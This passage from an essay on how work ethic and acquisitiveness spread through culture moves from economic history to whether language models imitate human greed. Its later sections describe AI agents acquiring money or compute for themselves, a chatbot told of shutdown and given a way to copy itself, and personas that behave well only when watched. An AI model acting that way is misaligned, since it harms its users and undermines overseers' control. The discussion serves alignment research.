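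People may have worked longer hours to keep affording the same goods rather than to buy more. Suppose a labourer's basic food, fuel and clothing cost 250 days' wages a year. If prices rise by a fifth and wages do not, he must work 300 days to live as he did before. But if the basics cost only 200 days' wages and he still works 300 days, he has a third of his earnings left for other things. Allen and Weisdorf (2010), in *Was there an 'industrious revolution' before the industrial revolution?*, calculated how many days English labourers had to work to buy a fixed basket of basic goods between about 1300 and 1830, and compared this with independent estimates of how many days people actually worked.

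In the countryside, they found two periods when labourers worked more, but they attributed both to hardship and saw no sign of a consumer revolution among rural labourers. In the towns, labourers increasingly worked more days than they needed to buy the basket, so they could have been buying the new goods. We can't tell from the extra days what they bought, and some may have been saving or supporting relatives. Voth relied heavily on London courts, so his witnesses may have been among the people whom de Vries's theory fits best.

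*The Transformation of Labor Supply in the Pre-Industrial World* suggests a way to tell whether people work longer because of hardship or because of new wants. Both can lengthen working hours, but in the paper's economic model only cheaper ways to enjoy one's earnings also make people respond more strongly to higher pay. A mower who has just discovered tea and tobacco will mow a third acre when the rate goes up. One who works long hours because bread has become expensive may instead stop earlier when the rate goes up, once he has earned enough for bread. The paper puts England in the first group and Italy in the second, with Japan as a possible addition.

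New wants can arise without cultural influence, since sugar appeals to people who have never heard anyone praise it. A labourer who buys a teapot because respectable neighbours own one is responding to a norm about consumption rather than saving. De Vries's households could therefore have become more industrious and more materialistic without saving anything.

### Merchants in Tokugawa Japan

The phrase "industrious revolution" originally referred to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868). Akira Hayami coined it in the 1970s after noticing that farmers in one region kept fewer draught animals as the population grew and did more of the work by hand. This seems like a response to scarce land, but Japan also had teachers who praised hard work and thrift. The sociologist Robert Bellah compared them with Weber's Protestants in *Tokugawa Religion* (1957).

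One of Bellah's main examples was Ishida Baigan, a farmer's son who worked for years as a clerk in a Kyoto merchant house and began giving free public lectures in 1729. Confucian scholars ranked merchants below samurai, farmers and artisans, and many thought merchants contributed nothing. Baigan replied that an honest merchant's profit was like a samurai's stipend, a fair reward for serving society. He told his listeners to work hard at their own occupations and avoid waste. His students turned his teaching into a movement called Shingaku, or "heart learning", with lecture halls in many parts of Japan.

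Bellah also discussed True Pure Land Buddhism, which was strong among the travelling merchants of Ōmi province. Its followers believed, like Calvinists, that they could not earn their own salvation. But they trusted the Buddha Amida to save all who relied on him, and could see diligent work as a way to show gratitude. Bellah thought loyalty was even more important. A merchant's heir was supposed to look after a business that belonged to his ancestors and descendants as much as to himself, which gave him a reason to build it up and spend little. People in Japan could therefore value work and saving without the anxiety about damnation that Weber considered important in Europe.

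The Japanese ethic seems to have followed commercial success at least as much as it caused it. The Mitsui family opened a shop in Edo, now Tokyo, in 1673, more than fifty years before Baigan's first lecture, and Osaka already had a sophisticated rice market. In the 1720s Mitsui Takafusa warned his family by describing how dozens of Kyoto merchant houses had lost their fortunes, many through extravagance or loans to feudal lords who did not repay them. Merchants who had seen their neighbours ruined did not need a religious reason to value thrift, though their grandchildren might have learned it as a moral rule. Bellah, like Weber, relied mostly on what teachers wrote, and did not test whether people who attended Baigan's lectures saved more than those who did not.

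### Does the ethic or the wealth come first?

Ethics of work and saving probably both cause accumulation and follow from it, but there is better evidence that they affect how people work than that they make societies richer. The Swiss votes and German working hours appear to reflect religious decisions from the sixteenth century, so present-day wealth cannot be the original cause of either. However, the Prussian incomes and the growth of German cities provide little evidence that Protestant attitudes produced large fortunes. *Randomizing Religion* assigned Protestant teaching at random, but historians cannot do this with the religions of the past.

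Weber described how an ethic could turn into an incentive. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, a cloth merchant in parts of continental Europe might work five or six hours a day, buy what the peasants brought him and spend much of his time in the tavern. Then a young man from one of the merchant families would begin to choose and supervise his weavers, visit customers, cut prices and put his profits back into the business. His competitors then had to work and reinvest as he did or go out of business, whether or not they believed in the ethic. An economist studying the trade a generation later could reasonably explain everyone's hard work by competition alone.

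Wealth can also weaken the ethic that helped to create it. Weber quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who thought religion made people industrious and frugal, and therefore rich, and feared that riches then made them proud and worldly. Wesley could not tell Methodists to stop working or waste their money, so he urged them to "gain all they can, and to save all they can", and then to give away all they could. Doepke and Zilibotti's model predicts a similar decline in the work ethic, as rich parents raise children who prefer leisure.

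## Studies of exposure to schoolbooks, television and preaching

Weber's Puritans heard sermons every week, but they also had Puritan parents, neighbours and customers, so historians cannot tell how much the sermons mattered. Other researchers have looked for people who read, watched or heard different things but lived under much the same conditions. These cases are the closest human counterpart to pretraining, in which a language model receives only text. If words and pictures alone can make people more acquisitive, it is more plausible that text could do the same to a model.

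### Achievement stories and economic growth

The psychologist David McClelland suspected that Weber's theory about Protestants was a special case of a more general pattern, in which any country would grow faster if its culture encouraged people to do things well. McClelland (1961), in *The Achieving Society*, tested this with stories from the reading books that children used in their second to fourth years of school. He obtained books from 23 countries for around 1925 and 40 for around 1950, and took 21 stories from each country. In the translated stories, all boys were named Peter, Bob or John and all girls Mary, Jane or Judy, so that the scorers would not know which country a story came from.

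A story about someone trying to do well earned two points, plus one for each further sign of the motive, such as hope of success or fear of failure. A story that was a doubtful case earned one point. Two experienced scorers agreed almost perfectly, and countries that scored high on one half of their stories tended to score high on the other half.

McClelland called this motive the need for achievement. In his introduction to the 1976 edition, he defined it as the desire to do something better, faster or with less effort, and regretted not having called it the need for efficiency. It differs from both acquisitiveness and the work ethic. He thought that a person with a strong need for achievement was "primarily interested in getting out of work". When young radicals in the 1960s told him that the motive was just a selfish wish for profit, he asked whether they wanted to be bad at playing the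 guitar. He expected the motive to lead people into business mainly because business rewards efficiency.

The scoring was also very literal. When McClelland applied it to folk tales, the Ashanti of West Africa scored low, although many of their stories are about Ananse, a spider who outwits everyone. In one, Ananse wins a butting contest with an elephant by driving a steel wedge into its head. The story doesn't count because it never mentions that Ananse wants to win or enjoys winning.

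McClelland measured growth by comparing each country's gain in electricity production with the gain expected from its starting level. The 1950 scores correlated at 0.43 with growth between 1954 and 1958, so they accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. His colleague David Winter later extended the period to 1950–67 and found a correlation of 0.39, though this is only partly a new test because the longer period includes the shorter one. McClelland also reported that scores from the 1925 readers predicted growth between 1929 and 1950.

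Lorenz Finison in 1976, and Allan Mazur and Eugene Rosa in 1977, tested McClelland's theory with later growth figures and could not reproduce the relationship between schoolbooks and growth. If schoolbooks really affected growth, the relationship should also appear in other years and with other economic measures.

Even a stable correlation would not show that the stories caused the growth. Children who were eight to ten in 1950 were at most eighteen in 1958, so few of them could have affected their country's electricity output by then. If a new government decided in 1948 to industrialise, it might build power stations and also commission school readers about a boy who invents a better plough. Electricity production would rise over the next decade even if no child opened the book. McClelland himself noticed that the Russian stories of the 1920s were clearly meant to give children traits that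 most peasants lacked.

He defended his result with an analysis by Kenneth Southwood, in which the achievement scores still predicted growth after adjustment for population, political competition and two other factors. But the analysis covered only about 40 countries and could not adjust for unmeasured factors, such as a government's determination to industrialise.

McClelland also compared the scores with stories by students in seven college and private-school samples and found almost no correlation (−0.10). Japan's school readers scored lower than Germany's or India's, for example, but its students scored higher. The students were mostly from well-off families, so they may not have been typical. McClelland suggested that the readers reflected "national aspirations" rather than the motives of any particular group. The scores may therefore be reasonable evidence of what the adults who choose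 schoolbooks approve of, but poor evidence that children learn to want the same things.

### Western television in East Germany

East Germany provides a much better test, because geography determined who could watch West German television, with its advertisements, game shows and wealthy characters. About a tenth of the population could not receive it, because they lived in the northeast, too far from the transmitters, or around Dresden, where hills blocked the signal. In a 1985 survey of young people, 66 percent of those in districts with reception watched Western channels every day, compared with 6 percent in the Dresden district.

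The two areas were otherwise similar. In 1955, before Western television became popular, shops sold goods worth 1,691 marks per person in the districts that would later have reception and 1,694 in the others. Few people could have moved to get better reception, since housing was scarce and only about 2.5 percent of East Germans changed their address in a typical year.

Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen* ("The influence of television consumption on our preferences"), used a survey of 3,564 East Germans from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents were 23 years old on average, and those with reception had been able to watch Western television for at least 15 years. They reported how important it was to them to acquire substantial property, such as land, a house or an expensive car. Hyll and Schneider estimated that watching Western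 television daily instead of never raised the probability of having high material aspirations from 9 to 14 percent.

The relative increase is large, but it amounts to five people in a hundred. All the respondents without reception came from the Dresden district, so other features of the district could have contributed. However, Hyll and Schneider found no regional difference in income aspirations in surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western channels.

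People in Dresden had about as many television sets as other East Germans, and the state channels they watched tended to portray material values negatively. The five-point gap could therefore mean that Western programmes encouraged acquisitiveness, that Eastern ones discouraged it, or both.

It is harder to know whether the viewers had learned a norm. A nurse in Leipzig who saw that West German nurses owned cars might have started to want one simply because she now knew it was possible. Hyll and Schneider emphasise comparison and habit, with viewers measuring themselves against richer people on the screen and becoming less satisfied with what they owned as they saw newer products. Neither process requires viewers to believe that getting rich is admirable.

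East Germans could not buy most of what they saw advertised until reunification in 1990. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016) used household surveys from 1993 and 1998 to examine what East Germans bought afterwards. The researchers reasoned that people who had learned to want more would earn more, save less or borrow more to buy it.

Bursztyn and Cantoni found no sign that Western television had raised total spending. In 1993, households in areas that had received it spent 0.8 percent less than other households, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Income, the likelihood of saving and the use of consumer credit also did not differ reliably. The same was true in 1998. Bursztyn and Cantoni caution that an effect on total spending might have disappeared before 1993, or that households might have wanted to spend more but been unable to.

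What people bought differed between the areas with and without reception. In the 1980s, West Germany's main channel carried less than 20 minutes of advertising a day, including almost seven minutes for food and drink, nearly three for soap, toothpaste and other body care, and only eight seconds for clothes. For each daily minute of advertising a category of goods had received, households in the areas with reception spent about 1.5 percent more on it in 1993 than households elsewhere, which came to about 4.4 percent more for body care. Both areas had about the same number of shops per head, so shops do not seem to explain the difference.

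The result depends heavily on food and drink, which made up almost a quarter of household budgets. Without that category, the estimated effect was larger but no longer statistically significant.

By 1998 the effect had shrunk to about an eighth of its 1993 size and was indistinguishable from zero. The gap between former viewers and people in Dresden could have closed because the former viewers lost their taste for advertised goods, or because people in Dresden acquired the same taste from the same advertisements after Western channels became available everywhere in 1990.

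Beliefs about work may have lasted longer. In *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs* (2012), Tanja Hennighausen used the same geographic differences in television reception to study what people thought determined success in life. She found that East Germans who had been able to watch Western television were more inclined to credit effort rather than luck, and that the difference persisted for several years after reunification. Someone who believes that effort brings success has a reason to work harder, whatever they want the money for.

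### Protestant lessons in the Philippines

*Randomizing Religion*, by Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan (2021), studied a deliberate attempt to change people's values, whereas East Germans watched Western television for their own enjoyment. An evangelical charity normally gave very poor Filipino households about four months of weekly classes that combined Protestant teaching with advice on health and earning a living. For the trial, some communities received the whole programme, some only the religious part, some only the practical part and some nothing. Random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of the religious teaching separately.

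Six months after the classes ended, households that had received the religious teaching were more religious and reported about 9 percent more income than those that had not. They did not work significantly more in total, and their consumption had not clearly changed. The trial therefore offers little support for the idea that Protestant teaching raises incomes by making people work longer hours. The researchers tentatively suggest that the teaching made people more persevering.

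People who had received the teaching also thought they were worse off relative to others, although their reported income was higher. This could be a sign of acquisitiveness, if they had begun to compare themselves with more prosperous people. But they may have started paying attention to their poverty because they now thought they could change it, or met better-off people through the church. The trial did not directly measure whether they wanted to accumulate more than they needed, and since they were very poor, wanting a higher income would not have been evidence of that.

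Thirty months after the classes, the groups no longer differed in how religious they were. The clearest lasting change was that more of those who had received the teaching called themselves Protestant. There was also mild evidence that they were consuming more and that they now rated their economic standing higher than other households did, whereas earlier they had rated it lower.

Besides hearing the teaching, participants met a pastor and their neighbours every week, and might have found a job or a loan through them. A radio sermon with the same content might therefore have had less effect.

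### Children and advertising

Advertising might influence children more than adults, because children have had less time to form habits. In a study published in 2013, Suzanna Opree and colleagues surveyed 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 twice, a year apart. Children who had seen more advertising at the start were more materialistic a year later, even after the researchers took their earlier materialism into account. The children's desire for advertised products entirely explained the link. On this account, a child first wants particular products, such as a pair of trainers, and this desire gradually turns into a belief that possessions matter.

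The study followed children over time, but the amount of advertising they saw was not randomly assigned. If some parents became keener on shopping during that year, they might have left the television on more and talked more about things to buy. Their children's materialism would then have risen along with their exposure to advertising, even if the advertisements had no effect.

These results seem to conflict with those from East Germany, where advertising changed what people bought but not how much they spent. One reason may be that adults have budgets. A household that buys more shampoo has to give up something else, work more or go into debt, while a nine-year-old can add trainers to a wish list without removing anything. That longer list can show up in a questionnaire but not in household accounts. The children's extra materialism might also fade once they have to pay for things themselves,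 which a one-year study cannot rule out.

### A glimpse of money

*Experimental insights into the socio-cognitive effects of viewing materialistic media messages* found, in an online experiment with 487 British adults, that momentary exposure to materialistic media could trigger materialism and opposition to welfare. Regular viewers of programmes that glorify wealth and fame were also more materialistic than people who rarely watched them, but this may be because materialistic people like those programmes.

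Earlier research on "money priming" is a reason for caution about such quick effects. From 2006, psychologists reported that even faint reminders of money made people less helpful and more self-reliant. In an experiment that Eugene Caruso and colleagues published in 2013, people who read on-screen instructions over a faint picture of banknotes then defended their country's social system more strongly than people who had not seen the banknotes.

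In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues reported repeating that experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and finding that the banknotes had essentially no effect. In 2015, Doug Rohrer, Harold Pashler and Christine Harris repeated four of Caruso's experiments with larger samples and also found no effect. A 2019 review of 246 money-priming experiments, by Paul Lodder and colleagues, found a positive effect on average, but also signs that studies with disappointing results had often gone unpublished.

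Small samples make this problem worse. The original banknote experiment had about 30 participants. With 15 people in each group, a difference must be at least about three quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, which is larger than most effects in psychology. If researchers publish only their significant results, every published experiment of that size will show a large effect, even when the true effect is zero.

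The failed replications do not refute the British study, which was much larger and used materialistic media rather than a faint picture of banknotes. But even if its result is right, people who give more materialistic answers just after seeing a luxury advertisement may have been reminded of a wish they already had. Researchers would have to question them again weeks later to show that they had learned anything.

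### Wanting more or choosing differently

The East German studies together suggest that long exposure can make some people want more, but the effect is small. The spending data don't necessarily contradict the survey of aspirations, because a change in a few people barely moves an average. If five more people in every hundred developed high aspirations, and each earned and spent 20 percent more as a result, average spending would rise by only 1 percent. Bursztyn and Cantoni's figures are not precise enough to rule out a rise that small. But they make it unlikely that decades of Western television left the typical household wanting much more than it would have otherwise, unless by 1993 the wish had faded or people couldn't act on it.

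The evidence that exposure affects which goods people choose is stronger than the evidence that it affects how much they want, because it comes from what households bought. The evidence on how much people want comes mostly from questionnaires, and some of those who said they wanted a house and an expensive car may never have done much to get them. How long either effect lasts is uncertain. The Philippine trial followed people for only two and a half years, and in East Germany the comparison group began watching the same channels.

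Text could have a larger effect on a language model than these small effects on people. The viewers in Leipzig were also influenced by their parents, jobs and socialist education, and the main West German channel carried less than 20 minutes of advertising a day. A model in pretraining learns only from its training text. Researchers can also change a model's training text and compare the result with an otherwise identical model, which McClelland could not do with a country.

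## The argument that language models imitate human acquisitiveness

A historian can spend a career on the robber barons without wanting to own a railway, and a model could likewise learn a great deal about greed from text without acting greedily. The argument that models nevertheless pick up acquisitiveness from people has four premises:

1. The text that models learn from contains many people and characters who seek wealth or power beyond their needs.
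2. A model cannot predict that text well without representing what those characters want and how it affects what they do.
3. Post-training makes an assistant mostly by selecting and refining characters the model has already learned.
4. This selection leaves some acquisitive motives in place.

If all four are true, an assistant may sometimes try to gain more than its task requires, even if it was never rewarded for doing so and had no plan that required it.

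Human writing is full of people seeking wealth and power. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) treat this as part of a broader range of social behavior. Following the social scientist Alan Fiske, they sort human relationships into sharing within a group, deferring to a superior, taking equal turns and trading at a price. They expect models to be cooperative by default because everyday cooperation is so common in the training text. But the text also includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps, and they expect models to reproduce these harsher patterns in situations where people have used them, such as a negotiation in which one side has all the leverage. They argue that post-training makes such patterns less prominent but doesn't remove them.

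### How a character becomes an assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how characters in text could turn into an assistant. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit others with the basic idea. They illustrate it with a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been after it for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that represents David's ambition has a basis for predicting this, which knowledge of grammar and job titles alone would not provide.

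When developers post-train a model to give a certain answer, the assistant becomes more like the sort of person who would have given it, because each sample answer is evidence about the assistant's character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that extra training on third-person stories alone can lead assistants to absorb traits from human characters they resemble.

Marks and colleagues also point to odd habits that assistants share with human writers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. It seems unlikely that any reward encouraged these statements, but people often write about their ancestors and clothes.

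In another example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words implying that it had a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible is a stock character in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Because the researchers supplied the premise of a secret goal, the result doesn't show that Claude was pursuing one. But it suggests that an assistant could imitate greedy fictional machines as well as human tycoons.

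Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in assistants to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment, rather than alien drives. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a messier process, in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. The result could include values that nobody intended, even if no speaker in the text had that combination of traits.

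Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), applies this idea to the desire for power. He rejects the common argument that training on many different tasks will inevitably teach models to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks that argument wrongly assumes a model that derives everything else from one narrow goal, whereas real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining. But he adds that a love of power could be one of those motives. An AI might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction or other text, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind could achieve. He does not think this outcome is inevitable, or that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable.

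Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so his agreement with Marks and colleagues is not independent support. Marks and colleagues also cite many findings that were known before they wrote, and a theory about which character would have given a certain answer can explain a wide range of results after the fact. Successful predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

### A mixture of characters

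A simple invented example shows how imitation could produce acquisitive behaviour. Suppose that a corpus contains many scenes in which someone has the chance to take a surplus, meaning more money than they need. Acquisitive characters make up 20 percent of the people in these scenes and take the surplus 90 percent of the time. Everyone else takes it 30 percent of the time. If the text gives no clue to who the character is, a well-trained base model should predict that the character takes the surplus with probability

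0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Now suppose that the character checks his share prices at the start of the scene, a detail that appears in 50 percent of the scenes with acquisitive characters and 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 scenes, it would appear in 100 of the 200 with acquisitive characters and 80 of the other 800. Acquisitive characters therefore account for 100 of the 180 scenes with the detail, or about 56 percent, and the predicted probability rises to about 63 percent. In scenes without the detail, it falls to about 37 percent. The detail affects the prediction only because it is evidence about the character, since it does not make the surplus any more useful.

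Developers can also set a model to choose its most probable continuation every time. The character would then never take the surplus when the probability of taking it was 42 percent, and always take it when the probability was 63 percent. This exaggerates the majority view more than young people do when they ask three adults and adopt the most common answer.

The example extends to post-training if, as some researchers think, a model treats each training conversation as evidence about the assistant's character and updates the probabilities. Marks and colleagues discuss this view but consider it somewhat too strong. Suppose developers train the model on three conversations in which the assistant leaves a surplus alone. Acquisitive characters leave a surplus alone 10 percent of the time and ordinary characters 70 percent, so the acquisitive share falls from 20 percent to less than 0.1 percent.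 The assistant would still take a surplus about 30 percent of the time, as ordinary characters do. Developers would need to train the model further to make the assistant more restrained than an ordinary person.

Characters who hide their greed would be harder to remove. Suppose that 1 percent of characters are acquisitive but always leave the surplus alone when a customer is present, and another 19 percent are openly acquisitive. After ten training conversations in which a customer is present and the assistant leaves the surplus alone, the secretly greedy characters would account for about 31 percent of the probability, because they fit the examples perfectly, while an ordinary character would probably have taken the surplus at least once. Developers could prevent this by including conversations in which nobody seems to be watching. Whether post-training leaves acquisitive motives in place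 therefore depends on which situations it covers.

### Goals outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an assistant's goals belong to its character. One extreme view is that the underlying model is like a shoggoth, an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the assistant as a mask. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals. In between, post-training might create a simple router that switches between characters. For example, if developers rewarded a shopping assistant for sales, the router might switch from a friendly adviser to a pushy salesman whenever a customer hesitated. The system would pursue revenue even if neither character cared about it, so examining the characters for greed would not reveal the problem.

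One of their experiments suggests that a post-trained model does more than predict what a character would say. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the assistant prefers and one it tends to avoid. The model had to complete the user's message, so the assistant's preferences should have made no difference. Yet it chose the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The post-trained model may have given the user some of the assistant's traits, or it may have acquired preferences of its own. If it has, a desire for money could also affect what it writes outside the assistant's replies.

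### When rewards create the wish for power

Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about shuffled rewards with colleagues in 2021, has also described how AI agents could become power-hungry without imitating anyone. On his website, TurnTrout, he notes that people will train agents to complete tasks reliably. Many tasks involve gaining money, computing power or access to something, so agents that gain these things will succeed more often. Training strengthens the parts of the network that led to success, and those parts may come to favour gaining power for the agent itself as well as its user.

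Turner imagines an agent that buys slightly more computing power than it needs "just in case" and, when it earns money online for its user, moves a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. The agent has no long-term plan and might even care about its user. Turner compares this behavior to sycophancy in chatbots, which he thinks arises because human raters reward answers that flatter them.

Reinforcement and imitation could also work together. Rewards can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes tries. If a model that has learned from text takes a surplus in 42 of every 100 attempts, training can reward this behaviour far more often than if the model did so only once. A model might therefore first act greedily because of what it learned from human text, and rewards for successful tasks might then make this a habit.

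Turner's website describes agents that seek power for themselves as likely, while TurnTrout's summary on the AI Alignment Forum gives this only "a decent chance". In a comment there, the essayist Gwern Branwen objects that Turner has merely redescribed instrumental convergence. Branwen argues that keeping savings or buying spare computing power is sensible, just as buying insurance is, even when an agent can't say what it will use them for. Branwen adds that every agent must eventually stop deliberating and act. In Branwen's example, muscles "intrinsically desire" to contract when told to, but their movements still serve the person's goals.

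The two accounts predict different behaviour when an agent learns that a precaution is useless. Suppose spare computing power costs £5 and has a 10 percent chance of preventing a £100 loss. Buying it saves £5 on average, after its cost, and an agent might buy it out of habit or because it has worked this out. Once it learns that the loss cannot happen, an agent that plans should stop buying, while one that values computing power for itself should continue. An agent following a crude rule of thumb might also continue for a while, so Branwen is right that the difference can be hard to see from outside.

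### Four tests

Four kinds of observation could help show whether acquisitive behaviour comes from imitation, planning or reinforcement. The table lists what we would expect to observe if each of these three were the only cause.

| Observation | Imitation | Planning | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the base model | Acquisitive wherever similar people in the text would be | Acquisitive only where resources would help reach a goal | Little sign of acquisitiveness |
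| Cultural cues, such as the voice of a monk or a tycoon | Strong effect | Little effect if money is equally useful | Little effect, unless the cue resembles the training tasks |
| Money that cannot help with the task | Takes it where people would | Leaves it | Takes it where gains used to bring rewards |
| Training on task rewards | No steady increase | Increases as planning improves | Increases if the tasks reward gains |

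A base model's ability to write in a tycoon's voice is weak evidence for this argument, since any competent model can do that. Better evidence would be how acquisitive the model's continuations are when the text gives no clue to the character, and whether the assistant trained from it shows similar tendencies. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that if the persona selection model is right, the base model should already contain all the ingredients of the assistant's character. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), patterns of internal activity linked to four personas emerged early in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B and then stayed stable. However, recent training text also contains a lot about earlier chatbots, so a base model may imitate habits that those chatbots got from reward training.

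Cultural cues can mislead because they may also contain information about the task. An assistant working in a tycoon's office might reasonably assume that its user wants to maximize profit. A better test would keep the instructions and rewards the same and change only something irrelevant to them, such as the proverb about money on the office wall.

The test with useless money resembles Hsee's experiment with the uneaten chocolates. For example, an agent might have to buy a £40 train ticket from an account that already holds £60 and will close as soon as the ticket arrives. A pop-up then offers it another £500 for filling in a form. Planning gives the agent no reason to accept if the instructions make clear that the account will close and the money will disappear. But this test cannot distinguish imitation from reinforcement, because either could lead the agent to fill in the form.

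In the one case measured in detail, reward training did not steadily increase the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, which includes self-preservation, deception and resistance to oversight as well as acquiring resources. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed OLMo-3 through training that rewarded answers a computer could check. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0 percent before this training, rose to 46.1 percent around step 200 and ended at 11.8 percent. In preliminary results for a larger version, the rate fell from 35.53 to 22.37 percent.

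These figures are evidence against the idea that any training on task rewards makes a model steadily more power-seeking. They are weaker evidence against Turner, who expects this only where gaining power helps with the tasks, because a model can solve most mathematics problems without gaining power. The 25 percent rate at the start is consistent with imitation, but the model had already learned from sample conversations and may also have been planning.

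The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* notes that someone with access to both a model and its training text can trace connections from an output to individual source texts. If a greedy answer depended mostly on memoirs of financiers, that would support the imitation explanation, whereas planning would be more plausible if the answer depended on manuals about budgeting for emergencies.

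### Machines without instincts

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in our ancestors. They pointed out that AI did not go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They concluded that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

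Their point about evolution is sound, but it rules out only one source of acquisitiveness. A model trained on text by people with evolved drives can reproduce the resulting behaviour without having the drives, just as an actor can play a hungry man without being hungry. Planning is another possible source. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton explains a chatbot's apparent wish to survive by arguing that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will see the need to survive. The article describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy no matter what, then gave it an email with news of its imminent shutdown and information on how it might copy itself. Planning could lead a chatbot to escape under those conditions, but so could imitation, because the set-up resembles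 the opening of a science fiction story.

Language models' lack of drives may still make a difference. A human miser is miserly at home as well as at work, but a model imitating a miser might stop acting greedy when the conversation changed topic, unless post-training had made greed part of the assistant's usual character.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) object to treating large models as agents at all. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. Stories have always passed on information through invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. The Knight essay repeats that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

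This objection weakens claims that a model wants money, but it partly supports the idea that models transmit acquisitive norms, since a technology that reorganises human culture will include what that culture teaches about getting rich. The imitation argument also doesn't require the model to want anything. If a program predicts what a greedy trader would do next and other software carries out the trade, money changes hands whether or not anything in the system wants it to. A Claude model, for example, has already run a vending machine business.

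Farrell and colleagues also note that large models tend to be more accurate in situations that are common in their training text than in rare ones. This suggests that models will imitate ordinary acquisitiveness, such as haggling and saving too much, better than elaborate, malicious schemes.

### What writers condemn and what they leave out

Much of the training text condemns greed, but a model can still learn from it how a miser behaves. To predict the text of *A Christmas Carol*, for example, it has to predict what Scrooge does before his change of heart. It also learns from such stories that kind and helpful characters are rarely misers. If developers then train the model to be kind and helpful, that training should make miserly behaviour less likely, even if none of the examples they use mentions money.

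The same process would not remove kinds of acquisitiveness that writers admire. Franklin presented constant earning as a virtue, and many modern books praise founders who never stop expanding. Marks and colleagues report research that places the assistant's character near those of helpful human professionals, some of whom give financial advice. An assistant with such a character might never steal but still urge a widow with ample savings to seek higher returns. If imitation is the main source of acquisitiveness in assistants, it should appear more often in respectable forms than in criminal ones.

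Writing is also a poor guide to how people behave. Newspapers report on billionaires far more than on people who are content with their wages, and few diarists admit to greed. McClelland's school readers, for example, revealed little about the motives of students in the same countries. In the invented example, if 20 percent of characters in the text are acquisitive but only 5 percent of real people are, people would take the surplus 33 percent of the time, but the model would predict 42 percent. Such biases don't prevent a model from learning acquisitiveness, but they could make it more or less acquisitive than the average person. A greedy model would therefore be weak evidence that people are equally greedy.

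### Whether imitation stays within human limits

Imitation could also make a model safer, because no human being has ever controlled all of humanity. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a model which took complete control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any person. They reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator would do so anyway. One, drawn from a story by Branwen, is that a model might come to predict its own actions as if it were a superintelligent AI in a story about the end of the world. They answer that the human author of such a story would not know how to take over the real world. A model imitating that author could therefore produce a villain's speeches and a vague strategy, but not a working plan.

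This is a good reply to fears that pure imitation would lead to human extinction, but it barely addresses more ordinary greed. Rockefeller, Fugger and many embezzlers were human, so a model could imitate any of them without exceeding human limits. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. A bookkeeper who skims £20 a month is a minor thief, but a million copies of an AI bookkeeper with the same habit would take £20 million a month.

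Cohen and Hutter's argument also applies only to systems that imitate people, and they think other kinds of AI are worth worrying about. Developers now train assistants with task rewards as well as on human text. The more a model learns by trial and error, the less human ability limits what it can do, and human restraint may limit it less too. Most people in the training text eventually stop trying to get more because they get tired, grow old or feel ashamed, but a training procedure that rewards profit gives a model no such reason to stop.

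## Experiments that change a model's training text or internal state

If language models imitate their training text, changing that text should change their behaviour even if their rewards stay the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, varying only the content about AI systems.

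### Adding and removing text about AI

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary corpus, including its documents about AI. For another, they used a list of forbidden terms to filter out documents about AI and sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 percent of the text. They trained two more models on the ordinary corpus plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. Some of these documents were science fiction, while others imitated news articles, research papers and lectures.

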